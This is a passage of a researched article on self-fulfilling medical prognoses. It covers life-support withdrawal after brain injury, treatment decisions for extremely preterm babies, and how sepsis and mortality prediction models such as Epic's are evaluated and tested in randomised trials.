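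A third hospital makes that assumption doubtful. It had the lowest mortality, and 13 of its 120 patients died. At the first hospital in the table, 22 patients died and life support wasn't withdrawn from any of them, so withdrawal can't explain the gap. Some of it may be chance, but the patients' injuries or the quality of their other care probably differed too.

Critics raised a related objection when the study came out. The researchers had adjusted for the patients' condition on arrival, but had no data on later scans, pressure inside the skull or response to surgery, all of which doctors use to make a forecast. Two patients with the same coma score on arrival may have very different chances two days later, and a hospital whose patients got worse would have good reason to withdraw life support more often.

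### Matching the patients who died

The American project TRACK-TBI has much more detailed records. It gathered data over seven and a half years on 1,392 intensive care patients at 18 trauma centres, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024). Ninety of them died after doctors withdrew life support, half within 5.4 days of the injury.

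In *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Sanders and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how those 90 patients would have done with continued treatment. Like Lagebrant and colleagues, they matched patients who had died after withdrawal with patients who had a similar estimated probability of withdrawal but had continued treatment. They found matches for 80. The other ten appear to have been the oldest and most severely injured, all of whom died within a week.

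The researchers knew the condition of 56 of the comparison patients after six months. Thirty-one (55%) had died. More than 30% of the survivors had become at least partly independent at home. If that share applies to the 25 people alive at six months, at least eight of them regained this independence, or about 14% of all 56. A family deciding about life support needs the 14% figure, because the 30% leaves out the patients who died despite treatment.

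Recovery was more common among patients whose doctors had been less likely to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. At least half of the survivors with an estimated probability of withdrawal below 27% were partly independent by six months. None of those with a probability between 27% and 70% were, although two of them could live independently after a year, with some limits on their work, leisure or relationships.

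These percentages are rough. If the comparison group started with 80 patients, the researchers had lost track of 24 of them by six months. Survival could then have been anywhere from 31%, if all 24 had died, to 61%, if all had lived.

The matching also had to correct for large differences between the groups. Healy, Edlow and Bodien report in *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* that the TRACK-TBI patients who died after withdrawal were 59 years old on average, compared with 43 for the others, and that 44% of them had needed surgery to remove part of the skull, compared with 14%. As with the Erlangen haemorrhage patients, matching can't correct for something a doctor noticed but nobody wrote down.

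Healy and colleagues used simulated patients to see how much this matters. Of these patients, 27.5% would have a good outcome if everyone's treatment continued. They then simulated doctors withdrawing life support from some patients and tried to recover the 27.5% figure in three ways: leaving out the patients who died after withdrawal, counting them all as poor outcomes, or giving extra weight to similar patients whose treatment continued.

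| Whose life support the simulated doctors withdrew | Leave them out | Count as poor outcomes | Give similar patients extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients who would have had a poor outcome anyway | 36.9% | 27.5% | 34.8% |
| Patients with certain recorded traits | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| Patients with those traits and one unrecorded trait | 34.1% | 25.4% | 28.2% |

The weighting method works well in the second row and is only slightly off in the third. But the unrecorded trait in the third row was no more important than any of the six recorded ones, and a more important trait would have caused a larger error. In the first row, where the doctors' forecasts were perfect, the method's estimate includes recoveries among the patients who died, though none of them would have recovered.

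Matching, like weighting, assumes that two patients with the same recorded traits have the same chance of recovery. Healy and colleagues doubt that real doctors are as accurate as those in the first row, which is reasonable because some patients recover after very poor forecasts. But if doctors can recognise hopeless cases somewhat better than the records alone would allow, the matched results from TRACK-TBI are somewhat too optimistic.

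Neurosurgeons in Pittsburgh later followed patients for two years. Their employer, the hospital group UPMC (2026), announced that more than one in three of the critically ill patients could have become partly independent if doctors had not withdrawn their treatment. The researchers had data on more than 500 patients with severe head injuries, but all came from one centre that had enrolled them through TRACK-TBI, so the result is not fully independent of the one from Sanders and his colleagues.

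The Pittsburgh data are more useful for showing how long recovery can take. Of the patients who were fully dependent on others three months after the injury, more than a third were partly independent after two years. These people had already survived the most dangerous period, so the figure does not apply to someone in the first week. Nearly a quarter of all survivors became partly independent between six months and two years, which a study that stopped at six months would have missed. Other researchers found that 62 of 79 patients (78%) who were in a vegetative state two weeks after a head injury regained consciousness within a year.

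Shawn Eagle, who led the Pittsburgh study, says in UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) that patients who recover well often don't follow commands until almost two weeks after the injury, but doctors often withdraw life support within three days. He says withdrawal is sometimes the right decision, but he wants doctors to allow more time when there are signs that a patient may recover.

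### Predicting the decision instead of the outcome

If hospitals have their own habits, a computer should be able to learn them. In *Machine Learning Models to Predict Withdrawal of Life-sustaining Therapy*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the American Academy of Neurology, Cobler-Lichter, Delamater and colleagues tested this on 155,639 American patients with severe head injuries. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 32,385 of them (20.8%), half within about 46 hours.

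The model predicted withdrawal with an AUC of 0.875 using only what was known when a patient arrived. Using data from the whole hospital stay raised the AUC only to 0.896. The three most important inputs were the patient's age, the best coma score in the emergency department and the hospital's own rate of withdrawal.

The abstract is not peer reviewed and carries a notice that the journal *Neurology* did not review it. *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Kusterbeck, 2025) lists an earlier version of the study in that journal, but the reference does not show whether that version was a full article.

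Cobler-Lichter and colleagues conclude that a hospital's "withdrawal culture" affects the decision regardless of the patient's condition. Their method can't fully support this, because it measures how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. The hospital's withdrawal rate may contribute partly because some hospitals receive patients who are sicker in ways the database does not record. The same problem arose with the Canadian hospitals, and a larger sample does not solve it.

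The result still matters to anyone who builds a model to predict death. Suppose two identical patients arrive at different hospitals. The first hospital withdraws life support from 10% of such patients and the second from 40%. A model that is given each patient's hospital can improve its accuracy by predicting a higher risk of death at the second. That prediction would be correct, but the family would learn more from it about the hospital's treatment policy than about the patient's injury.

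Ayham Alkhachroum, one of the researchers, told Kusterbeck that hospitals should use the models to audit their own practice, for example by checking whether they withdraw life support unusually early. He opposes using them to decide about individual patients, because they predict "what is likely to happen, not what ought to happen". May Hua, an intensive care specialist at Columbia University, doubts that such forecasts would sway families. She says existing scores routinely put a patient's risk of death at 80% or 90% without changing whether the family wants to withdraw treatment. If she is right, families may be harder to influence than the doctors who advise them.

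### Babies born at 22 to 24 weeks

A pregnancy normally lasts about 40 weeks. A baby born at 22 weeks weighs roughly half a kilogram and is very unlikely to survive without help breathing. If the staff believe no baby born this early can survive, they may offer comfort care, which means keeping the baby warm and free of pain until it dies. The hospital then records another death at 22 weeks, and the next parents hear that babies born this early do not survive there.

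*Between-Hospital Variation in Treatment and Outcomes in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Rysavy, Li and colleagues, 2015) studied 4,987 babies born before 27 weeks at 24 American hospitals between 2006 and 2011. A baby counted as actively treated if staff tried any of several potentially life-saving measures after birth, such as a breathing tube, a ventilator or chest compressions. The researchers checked which children were alive, and how severely impaired they were, about a year and a half to two years after their due dates.

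| Weeks of pregnancy | Actively treated | Survival, all babies | Survival, treated babies | Treated babies who survived without severe impairment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22.1% | 5.1% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| 23 | 71.8% | 23.6% | 33.3% | 25.2% |
| 24 | 97.1% | 54.9% | 56.6% | 46.1% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 61.4% |
| 26 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 75.7% |

Every untreated baby whose outcome was known died within a day, so the two survival columns have a simple relationship:

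survival of all babies = share treated × survival of treated babies

At 22 weeks, 22.1% of babies were treated and 23.1% of those survived, which gives an overall survival rate of about 5.1%. That rate is low mostly because doctors rarely treated these babies. A quarter of hospitals treated 7.7% of them or fewer, and at least a quarter treated all of them. If treatment worked equally well everywhere, a hospital that treated 7.7% would record a survival rate of about 1.8% and one that treated everyone would record 23%, so parents at the two hospitals would hear very different forecasts for the same baby.

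Probably fewer than 23% of the untreated babies would have survived if they had been treated. The treated babies were slightly heavier, and 28% of their mothers had received steroids before the birth to help the baby's lungs mature, compared with 5% of the untreated babies' mothers. Doctors were presumably more likely to treat the babies who looked strongest, and may have given steroids because they already planned to treat.

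Comparing whole hospitals largely avoids this problem, because it counts every baby born alive, whether or not the staff treated it. Rysavy and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as birth weight and sex, and found that hospitals that treated more babies had more survivors, both with and without impairment. If the additional babies had been beyond help, treating them would have delayed their deaths without producing more survivors.

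Among babies born at 22 and 23 weeks, differences in how often hospitals gave treatment accounted for 78% of the variation in survival between hospitals. They accounted for 75% of the variation between hospitals in survival without severe impairment, but only 41% for survival without moderate or severe impairment. Most of the total variation in survival was between babies in the same hospital. The hospital of birth accounted for about 13% of the total, and about 3% after the researchers adjusted for treatment rates.

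Babies born on the last two days of week 22 or 23 of pregnancy were significantly more likely to receive treatment than those born earlier in the same week. Yet estimates of how far a pregnancy has progressed are usually uncertain by at least five days. Rysavy and colleagues suggest that doctors and families "round up", so that a baby who seems to be almost 23 weeks old gets the treatment usual at 23 weeks. Some babies' survival may therefore have depended on a difference of a few days in an imprecise estimate.

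### How the limit of viability moves

The records provide little evidence about whether treatment helps babies born even earlier. In the American hospitals, 129 babies were born before 22 weeks and weighed at least 400 grams. All died within 12 hours, but only two had received active treatment. Their deaths fit the belief that treatment is useless at this age, but only the survival of one of the two treated babies could have contradicted it.

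A limit like this moves when some hospitals treat babies whom others consider hopeless. *Regional variation in cost of neonatal intensive care for extremely preterm infants* notes that doctors once regarded babies born at 23 and 24 weeks as unviable. By the time of the American study, nearly all hospitals were treating babies born at 24 weeks, and more than half of those babies survived. Most hospitals were still undecided about babies born at 22 weeks. Five of the 24 hospitals treated every baby born at 22 weeks or later, and without hospitals like these, very few babies would have survived to show that treatment could work.

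Official advice at that time generally opposed active treatment before 22 weeks and varied for later births. The main American associations of paediatricians and obstetricians recommended deciding case by case, based on the parents' wishes and the latest survival figures. This is sensible only if those figures separate treated from untreated babies. A hospital that follows the advice but uses its own figures for both groups combined will repeat its old policy.

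Outcomes still differ between hospitals despite progress since then. *Center-specific variation in outcomes for extremely premature, extremely low birth weight neonates* (Kalyanam, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,627 babies at three American units between 2013 and 2023. It reports that survival among such babies has improved significantly but still varies widely between units, because of differences in both care and patients. The babies studied had all reached intensive care, so the figures leave out any who died in the delivery room. *Geographic Variation in Active Perinatal Management and Outcomes for Extremely Preterm Infants* (Williams, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared treatment and outcomes across regions of New South Wales, Australia.

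### When is a self-fulfilling prophecy objectionable?

In 2009 a medical ethicist argued that self-fulfilling prophecies are unavoidable in intensive care and not always wrong. For example, if each patient in a group has a 1% chance of survival with long and unpleasant treatment, but only 10% of families choose to continue, survival in the group falls to 0.1%. The forecast raises the death rate, but it is correct, the families understand it, and most of them reasonably decide that the treatment is not worth it.

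Like Mertens and colleagues, the ethicist did not blame doctors who act on good evidence. The ethicist distinguished what doctors ought to do given the evidence from what they ought to do if they knew everything.

The ethicist was more troubled by doctors misleading a family about the evidence. A doctor may tell parents that every previous baby born at 22 weeks has died, without mentioning that the hospital did not try to save them. The statement is true, but the parents will think it describes the chance of survival with treatment.

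Using the wrong survival figure can reverse a decision. The ethicist gave an example in which survival without severe impairment has a value of 1, survival with it −0.5, a prolonged death in hospital −0.3, and an immediate death without intensive care 0. Suppose that parents expecting a baby at 23 weeks share these values and count every death after treatment as a prolonged one. From the figures for all babies, they would calculate the value of treatment as:

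0.179 − (0.5 × 0.057) − (0.3 × 0.764) ≈ −0.08

From the figures for treated babies, they would get:

0.252 − (0.5 × 0.081) − (0.3 × 0.667) ≈ +0.01

The first result favours comfort care and the second narrowly favours treatment, although the parents' values have not changed. Other parents might weigh the outcomes differently, and many would refuse to put numbers on them. But no parents can apply their values properly if the forecast assumes some babies will go untreated.

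This example also limits the defence that a doctor was following the best available evidence. A doctor in 1990 may have had no better figures than her own hospital's. Rysavy and colleagues have since published separate results for treated babies and warned that figures combining treated and untreated babies may produce a "self-fulfilling" prognosis. A doctor who knows this and still quotes the combined figure can't use that defence.

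### What a difference between hospitals can prove

Comparing hospitals would be almost as good as a randomised trial if chance decided which hospital treated each patient and the hospitals differed only in how readily they withheld or withdrew treatment. Any difference in survival would then come from that policy. Ambulances usually take injured drivers to a hospital for reasons unrelated to how readily it withdraws life support, which brings the choice closer to chance. But specialist centres also receive transfers, and a pregnant woman may move to a hospital because it offers more treatment.

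Families can differ too. In *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, Abboud, Jutras and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 studies of adults with severe brain injuries. Most of the studies that examined race found that doctors withdrew life support more often from White patients than from others, and withdrawal was consistently more common among older patients. If one hospital's patients are older, or their families are more willing to agree to withdrawal, it will have more withdrawals even if its doctors make the same forecasts as doctors elsewhere. Rysavy and colleagues could not tell whether hospitals differed because of their policies, their culture or the parents they served. Variation between hospitals can therefore show that treatment affects survival without showing that doctors withheld it because of a pessimistic forecast.

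The other main alternative explanation is that hospitals differ in skill. Some hospitals in the American study treated every baby born at 24 weeks, so differences in the decision to treat can't explain why adjusted survival among them ranged from 42.4% to 69.9%. Chance could explain a good part of that range, since the average hospital had only about 48 babies of this age, but probably not all of it. In China, *Mortality and Morbidity in Infants <34 Weeks' Gestation in 25 NICUs* compared neonatal units using only babies who had received complete care. After adjustment for how ill the babies were on admission, nine units had significantly higher odds of death or serious complications than the reference unit, and three had lower odds.

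A hospital that is good at treating very small babies may also be more willing to try. Its high survival rate would then partly reflect its skill, and a less capable hospital that copied its policy would save fewer babies. Rysavy and colleagues found no link between survival and the number of extremely preterm babies a hospital delivered, which counts against the simple idea that hospitals with more practice get better results. They also found that treatment rates explained almost none of the variation at 25 and 26 weeks, but this does not rule out a difference in skill, because nearly every hospital treated every baby at those ages and treatment rates hardly differed. A more informative test would be whether the hospitals that treat most babies at 22 weeks also get unusually good results at 26 weeks. If they do, skill is probably part of the explanation.

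The adjustments can also hide some of the effect of a hospital's attitude. Rysavy and colleagues adjusted for whether the mother had received steroids, which makes the babies more comparable. But a hospital that expects a baby to live is more likely to give steroids, so the adjustment removes part of the benefit of its optimism. Hemphill's use of mechanical ventilation as a stand-in for coma raised a similar problem.

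The preterm results are stronger evidence than the head injury results. Hospitals differed more sharply in whether they treated at all, the researchers counted every baby born alive, and survival was higher where hospitals treated more often. Patients' condition after arrival could explain much of the difference between the Canadian trauma centres, and the TRACK-TBI estimate depends on how well the matching worked.

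In both cases, the evidence concerns patients doctors disagree about. Comparing hospitals can show what happens to babies born at 22 weeks because some hospitals treat them and others don't. It shows almost nothing about the ten TRACK-TBI patients who had no match, because hardly anyone continued treatment for patients like them, or about babies born before 22 weeks, because hardly anyone started treating them.

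## Hospital algorithms that call for more care

Many hospital prediction models are meant to bring patients more treatment. Suppose a program warns a nurse that a patient may be developing a dangerous infection, a doctor starts antibiotics, and the patient recovers. The hospital's records then show a warning followed by no bad outcome, which an auditor would count as a false alarm. The prediction was self-defeating because it led to the treatment that helped the patient, and the model's accuracy score fell as a result.

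### Two alarms with the same record

In a hypothetical ward with 1,000 patients, an alarm marks 100 as likely to die. If the staff ignored it, 50 of the marked patients and 20 of the other 900 would die. Instead, they respond to every alarm and save 40 of the 50.

A second ward also has 1,000 patients and an alarm that marks 100 of them. This alarm is poor at finding patients in danger, and the staff's response to it helps nobody. Ten of the marked patients and 20 of the others die, and the same people would have died without the alarm.

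| | First ward, alarm ignored | First ward, staff respond | Second ward, staff respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 marked | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths among the other 900 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value (share of alarms that came true) | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (share of deaths the alarm had marked) | 71% | 33% | 33% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The last two columns are identical, although one alarm saves 40 lives and the other saves none. An auditor with only the records could not tell the two alarms apart.

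How bad the first alarm looks depends on how well the staff respond:

observed risk = risk without a response × (1 − share of alarms acted on × share of deaths the response prevents)

If the staff responded fully to every alarm, the observed risk would be 50% × (1 − 1 × 0.8) = 10%. If they acted on a random half of the alarms, it would be 30%. The alarm would then look three times as reliable, even though 20 more people would die.

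Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more effective the model and the treatment are, the faster the model appears to degrade. In the first ward, the degradation is only apparent, because the alarm still finds the same 50 people in danger.

Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues accepted this in their 2019 reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*. But they said it was not enough for developers to include treatments in their models, as Lenert and his co-authors proposed, because staff deciding whether to intervene need to know the patient's risk if they don't. A model that learns from treated patients estimates a different risk, and may label high-risk patients as low risk because earlier patients like them were rescued.

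Updating a successful model can undo its benefit, as in Liley and colleagues' example of the dangerous drug. If the first ward retrained its model and set the alarm to sound only above 20%, the alarm would stop sounding and the 40 deaths would return. Sperrin and colleagues also warned that hospitals that update their models in batches may not notice a problem until long after it starts.

### Several models in one hospital

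Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how large these effects could be in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023). They started with the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. In the simulation, they varied how often doctors acted on a model's warnings and how well the treatments worked, and changed the patients' outcomes accordingly.

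In the first scenario, a hospital used a model that predicts death and then retrained it once. The researchers kept the model's sensitivity at 90% and measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly raised no alarm. Specificity fell by between 9% and 39% after retraining, probably because patients whom the alarm had saved entered the new data as survivors, which made their warning signs look less dangerous. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the model had to raise the alarm at a lower level of risk, which flagged more patients who would have survived anyway.

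In the second scenario, the hospital first used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and later built a new model to predict death. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the new model learned from data that the first had already altered. Its specificity fell by 8% to 15%. A developer could easily miss this, because nobody had used the new model on a patient.

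In the third scenario, the hospital ran both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Suppose both models assess a patient in the morning, and doctors respond to the kidney warning by changing her drugs and fluids. The morning's forecast of death was made before her treatment changed. *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, an account from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), explains that each forecast would need freshly gathered data, which can be costly or impractical.

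These ranges are wide because the result depends on how often doctors follow the model and how well the treatment works. Hospitals rarely know either in advance. The simulation also had to assume that acting on the warnings helps patients, so it can't show that any real model helps them. Vaid and colleagues tested only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data, and found no way of updating models that worked in every situation.

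Researchers recommend that hospitals record which patients a prediction has affected. They also want developers to simulate the strategy for updating a model at each hospital before using it, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A record of alarms would help separate a model's effects from outside changes, such as the first wave of COVID-19, when the pattern of sepsis alerts shifted so much that one hospital temporarily turned them off. But if staff respond to every alarm, even a perfect record can't show what would have happened to those patients without a response.

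### The dispute over Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a 2026 paper, cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released a model to warn staff of sepsis early, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

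Andrew Wong and his colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,500 stays in their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and published the results in 2021. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Epic's own documents gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. According to a summary from NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18% of all stays.

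Epic disputed what these numbers meant, arguing that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is 7% of the sepsis cases, and about one patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alarm. Whether the alarms are worthwhile depends on how much work each one causes and how much the 183 patients would have gained from earlier treatment.

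The two sides had also identified sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, and the Michigan team used criteria from American public health agencies. A Michigan team member said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

#### Could treatment explain the poor score?

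The Michigan figures closely resemble those from the first ward, where the alarm saved lives. Perhaps Epic's model also flagged patients in danger, and doctors treated them before they met the criteria for sepsis.

Responses to the alarm itself can't be the explanation, because the 2021 study left out the stays in which the model could have alerted staff, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They included such stays in their own study of the same hospital and got nearly the same AUC, 0.62.

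Doctors also treat infections without any prompting from a computer. If a patient had a high score and her doctor prevented sepsis by giving antibiotics on his own initiative, the study would have counted the score as a false alarm. The records don't show how often this happened, but we can calculate how often it would need to have happened. The model raised alarms in about 6,900 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. Suppose that doctors had prevented another 843 cases among the remaining 6,100 or so, one for each case that occurred. The positive predictive value would double to 24%, but sensitivity would rise only to:

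(843 + 843) / (2,552 + 843) ≈ 50%

The model could have caught 80% of sepsis cases only if doctors had prevented about 6,000 of them, which would mean that nearly every false alarm was a prevented case. Prevention could therefore explain part of the low positive predictive value, but very little of the model's failure to flag 1,709 patients who developed sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues found that treatment had probably affected the score in the other direction. They studied 77,582 stays between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant blood test before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it could detect that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The researchers therefore calculated its accuracy three times, each time with fewer of its predictions:

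| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of alarms were right in a hospital where 4.9% of patients had sepsis, so staff would have done about as well by picking patients at random.

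Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because predicting sepsis earlier is harder. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and drug orders on record at the time of the first relevant order, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The researchers also built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from the harder task and the rest from losing information about what doctors were doing.

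The Michigan data therefore support a fairly firm conclusion that the first version of the model did not pick out sepsis patients at that hospital before their doctors began to act. But the data can't show whether the alarm helped anyone. A late warning may still hurry a doctor who has ordered a blood test and then been called away to another patient. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had used the model in different ways and published evidence of better patient outcomes.

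#### A better model and a new problem

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when staff suspect sepsis), the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. The old model ran on the same patients without showing staff its predictions, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 against the sepsis criteria.

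This is a real improvement, although most alarms were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 13% to 26%.

This time the alarms were live, so they could influence the results. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if her organs were failing and staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alarm could be self-fulfilling if it prompted a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs were failing for some other reason, because the study would then count her as a correctly predicted sepsis case. An alarm could also be self-defeating if it led to early treatment that stopped a patient's organs from failing, because the study would then count the alarm as false.

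Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alarms may have inflated the model's accuracy. They are reassured that the sepsis rate did not change after the new version arrived, and that the hospitals had already been using alarms from the old one. The steady rate is only partly reassuring, because extra diagnoses and prevented cases could offset each other. The comparison between the two versions may also be slightly unfair, since only the new one could influence which patients doctors tested. The researchers would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals relied on the alarms for patient care.

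By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first. The 2026 study was not designed to test whether either version reduced deaths.

### Trials that switched the alarm on at random

Yasir Tarabichi, one of the researchers on the 2026 study, had already led a small trial of the first version in a Cleveland emergency department, published in 2022 as *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*. About 600 patients received ordinary care, either alone or with a visible warning in their record and a message to the department's pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without. Patients in the warning group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days against 22.5.

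A model that had ranked patients poorly in Michigan apparently helped patients in Cleveland. The Cleveland trial was small and took place in one department, and the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the model. Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation of the Epic model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Still, the Cleveland trial provides evidence about patients' outcomes, which neither Michigan study could do.

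*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Yaseen Arabi and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) reports a much larger sepsis trial of a simpler alarm, with about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. Each ward switched from silent to active alerts at a randomly chosen time. The alerts used Quick SOFA, a score based on low blood pressure, fast breathing and confusion. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with active alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Wong and colleagues write that Epic's second version predicts sepsis better than Quick SOFA does. A hospital choosing by accuracy would therefore prefer Epic's model, even though Quick SOFA is the one with a large trial showing fewer deaths.

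#### Electrocardiogram alerts in Taiwan

The ICH Score and a Taiwanese AI system both predict death, but doctors responded to the Taiwanese system's predictions with more treatment. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues described a trial of the system with 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. The system read patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and estimated their risk of dying. In the intervention group, it sent doctors a report and a warning about patients at high risk.

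Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group had died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). That is about one fewer death per 140 patients. The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.69. These high-risk patients received more intensive care in the intervention group than in the control group. We would expect this pattern if the warnings worked by directing treatment to the patients they flagged.

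The overall result is only just statistically significant. One secondary result also looks implausibly strong. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the intervention group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The confidence interval for the reduction in risk runs from 44% to 99%, so the true effect could be much smaller.

The trial also shows how to measure the accuracy of an alarm in use without counting the deaths it prevents as errors. In the intervention group, deaths among flagged patients fell by roughly 30%, so the system's warnings would have come true less often there. Doctors in the control group received no warnings, so researchers can compare the forecasts for that group with outcomes the system did not influence. They can also compare deaths in the two groups to estimate how much good the warnings do.

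#### Conversations with cancer patients

A forecast of death can also prompt a conversation instead of a treatment. In 2020, Christopher Manz and colleagues published a trial at nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. An algorithm estimated each patient's chance of dying within 180 days. The researchers wanted clinicians to discuss goals and wishes with high-risk patients, those whose estimated risk was at least 10%. Each week, clinicians received a list of up to six such patients with upcoming appointments, and a comparison of their own record of having these conversations with their colleagues'. On the day of an appointment, a text message reminded them to have the conversation. Groups of clinics started the programme at different, randomly chosen times.

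With the programme, clinicians had these conversations at 15.2% of high-risk patients' visits, compared with 3.6% without it. A longer follow-up, published in 2023, covered 20,506 patients. Among patients who died, the share who received cancer drugs in their last days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The researchers found no effect on hospice enrolment, deaths in hospital or intensive care at the end of life.

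Stopping chemotherapy shortly before death spares patients its side effects, and many would want that. But it also means less treatment after a poor forecast, as in the brain haemorrhage cases. The 10.4% and 7.5% cover only people who died, so they can't show whether the conversations changed who died or when. Comparing survival among everyone the algorithm marked, with and without the programme, would address that question. The question matters more here than in the Taiwanese trial because a conversation can lead a patient to choose more treatment or less.

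#### Telling the two wards apart

If the two invented wards had each switched their alarm on for a random half of patients, the difference between the wards would have been obvious. In the first, about 70 of every 1,000 patients would have died without the alarm and 30 with it. In the second, 30 would have died either way. Researchers would not have needed to assume anything about which patients the staff had saved, because the half without the alarm would have shown how many patients die when staff have no alarm to respond to.

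A trial of this kind tests the forecast together with the message, the people who receive it and the treatment they can offer. The Pennsylvania clinicians received reminders and comparisons with colleagues along with the forecasts, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. To isolate the forecast's effect, researchers would have to give another group the same reminders about patients chosen without the algorithm. A hospital that installed Epic's model but had no pharmacist to receive the messages could not assume it would get the Cleveland result.

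## What exposed the harm, and which fixes worked

Researchers could measure what the Saudi and Taiwanese alarms did because some patients' doctors never received them. Where a poor forecast led to less treatment, the evidence mostly came from unplanned differences, such as a hospital or country that kept treating patients whom others gave up on. Those comparisons were slow to appear, but people had warned of the harm long before anyone could say how many patients it affected.

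### When the warnings appeared

It is hard to say when a bedside habit began, so the second column gives the earliest patients or tools with a known date. The habits are probably older.

| Practice | Earliest date | Early warning in print | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting care after brain haemorrhage | Patients from 1997; ICH Score published in 2001 | 2001 | American guidelines advised against first-day orders in 2007 and recommended a longer delay in 2015 |
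| Withdrawal after cardiac arrest | American guideline on prognosis, 2006 | 2009 for intensive care in general; 2012 for cardiac arrest | New European timings by 2015; two-sign rule in 2021 |
| Withdrawal after head injury | Patients from 2005 | 2011 | No clear change; withdrawal within three days is still common |
| Comfort care for babies born at 22 or 23 weeks | Births from 2006 | 2009 for intensive care in general; 2015 for these babies | Hospitals changed at different times |
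| Epic's sepsis alarm | Released in 2018 | 2019 for such models in general; 2021 for Epic's | New version in 2022; over 100 organisations still had the old one in 2025 |

Mertens and colleagues cite the 2009 and 2012 warnings. One is an ethics paper on self-fulfilling prophecies in intensive care. The other is a short article on whether poor survival after cardiac arrest is, in the words of its title, "a self-fulfilling prophecy or biologic destiny".

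Becker and her colleagues published their warning about brain haemorrhage in the same year as the ICH Score. An American presidential commission had given an earlier warning in 1983, when it insisted that a do-not-resuscitate order should not affect other treatment. The haemorrhage guidelines did not advise against first-day orders until 2007. The harm may therefore have lasted for decades, but it was known for part of that time.

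Doctors had no estimate of how large the harm was. In 2001 nobody could say how many haemorrhage patients would have lived with full treatment, and the studies that tried to answer this came out in 2015 and 2017. For cardiac arrest, the large comparison with Korean and Italian patients appeared in 2025. A doctor in 2005 could have known that her forecasts might be self-fulfilling, but she couldn't have told whether one patient in a hundred or one in five died as a result.

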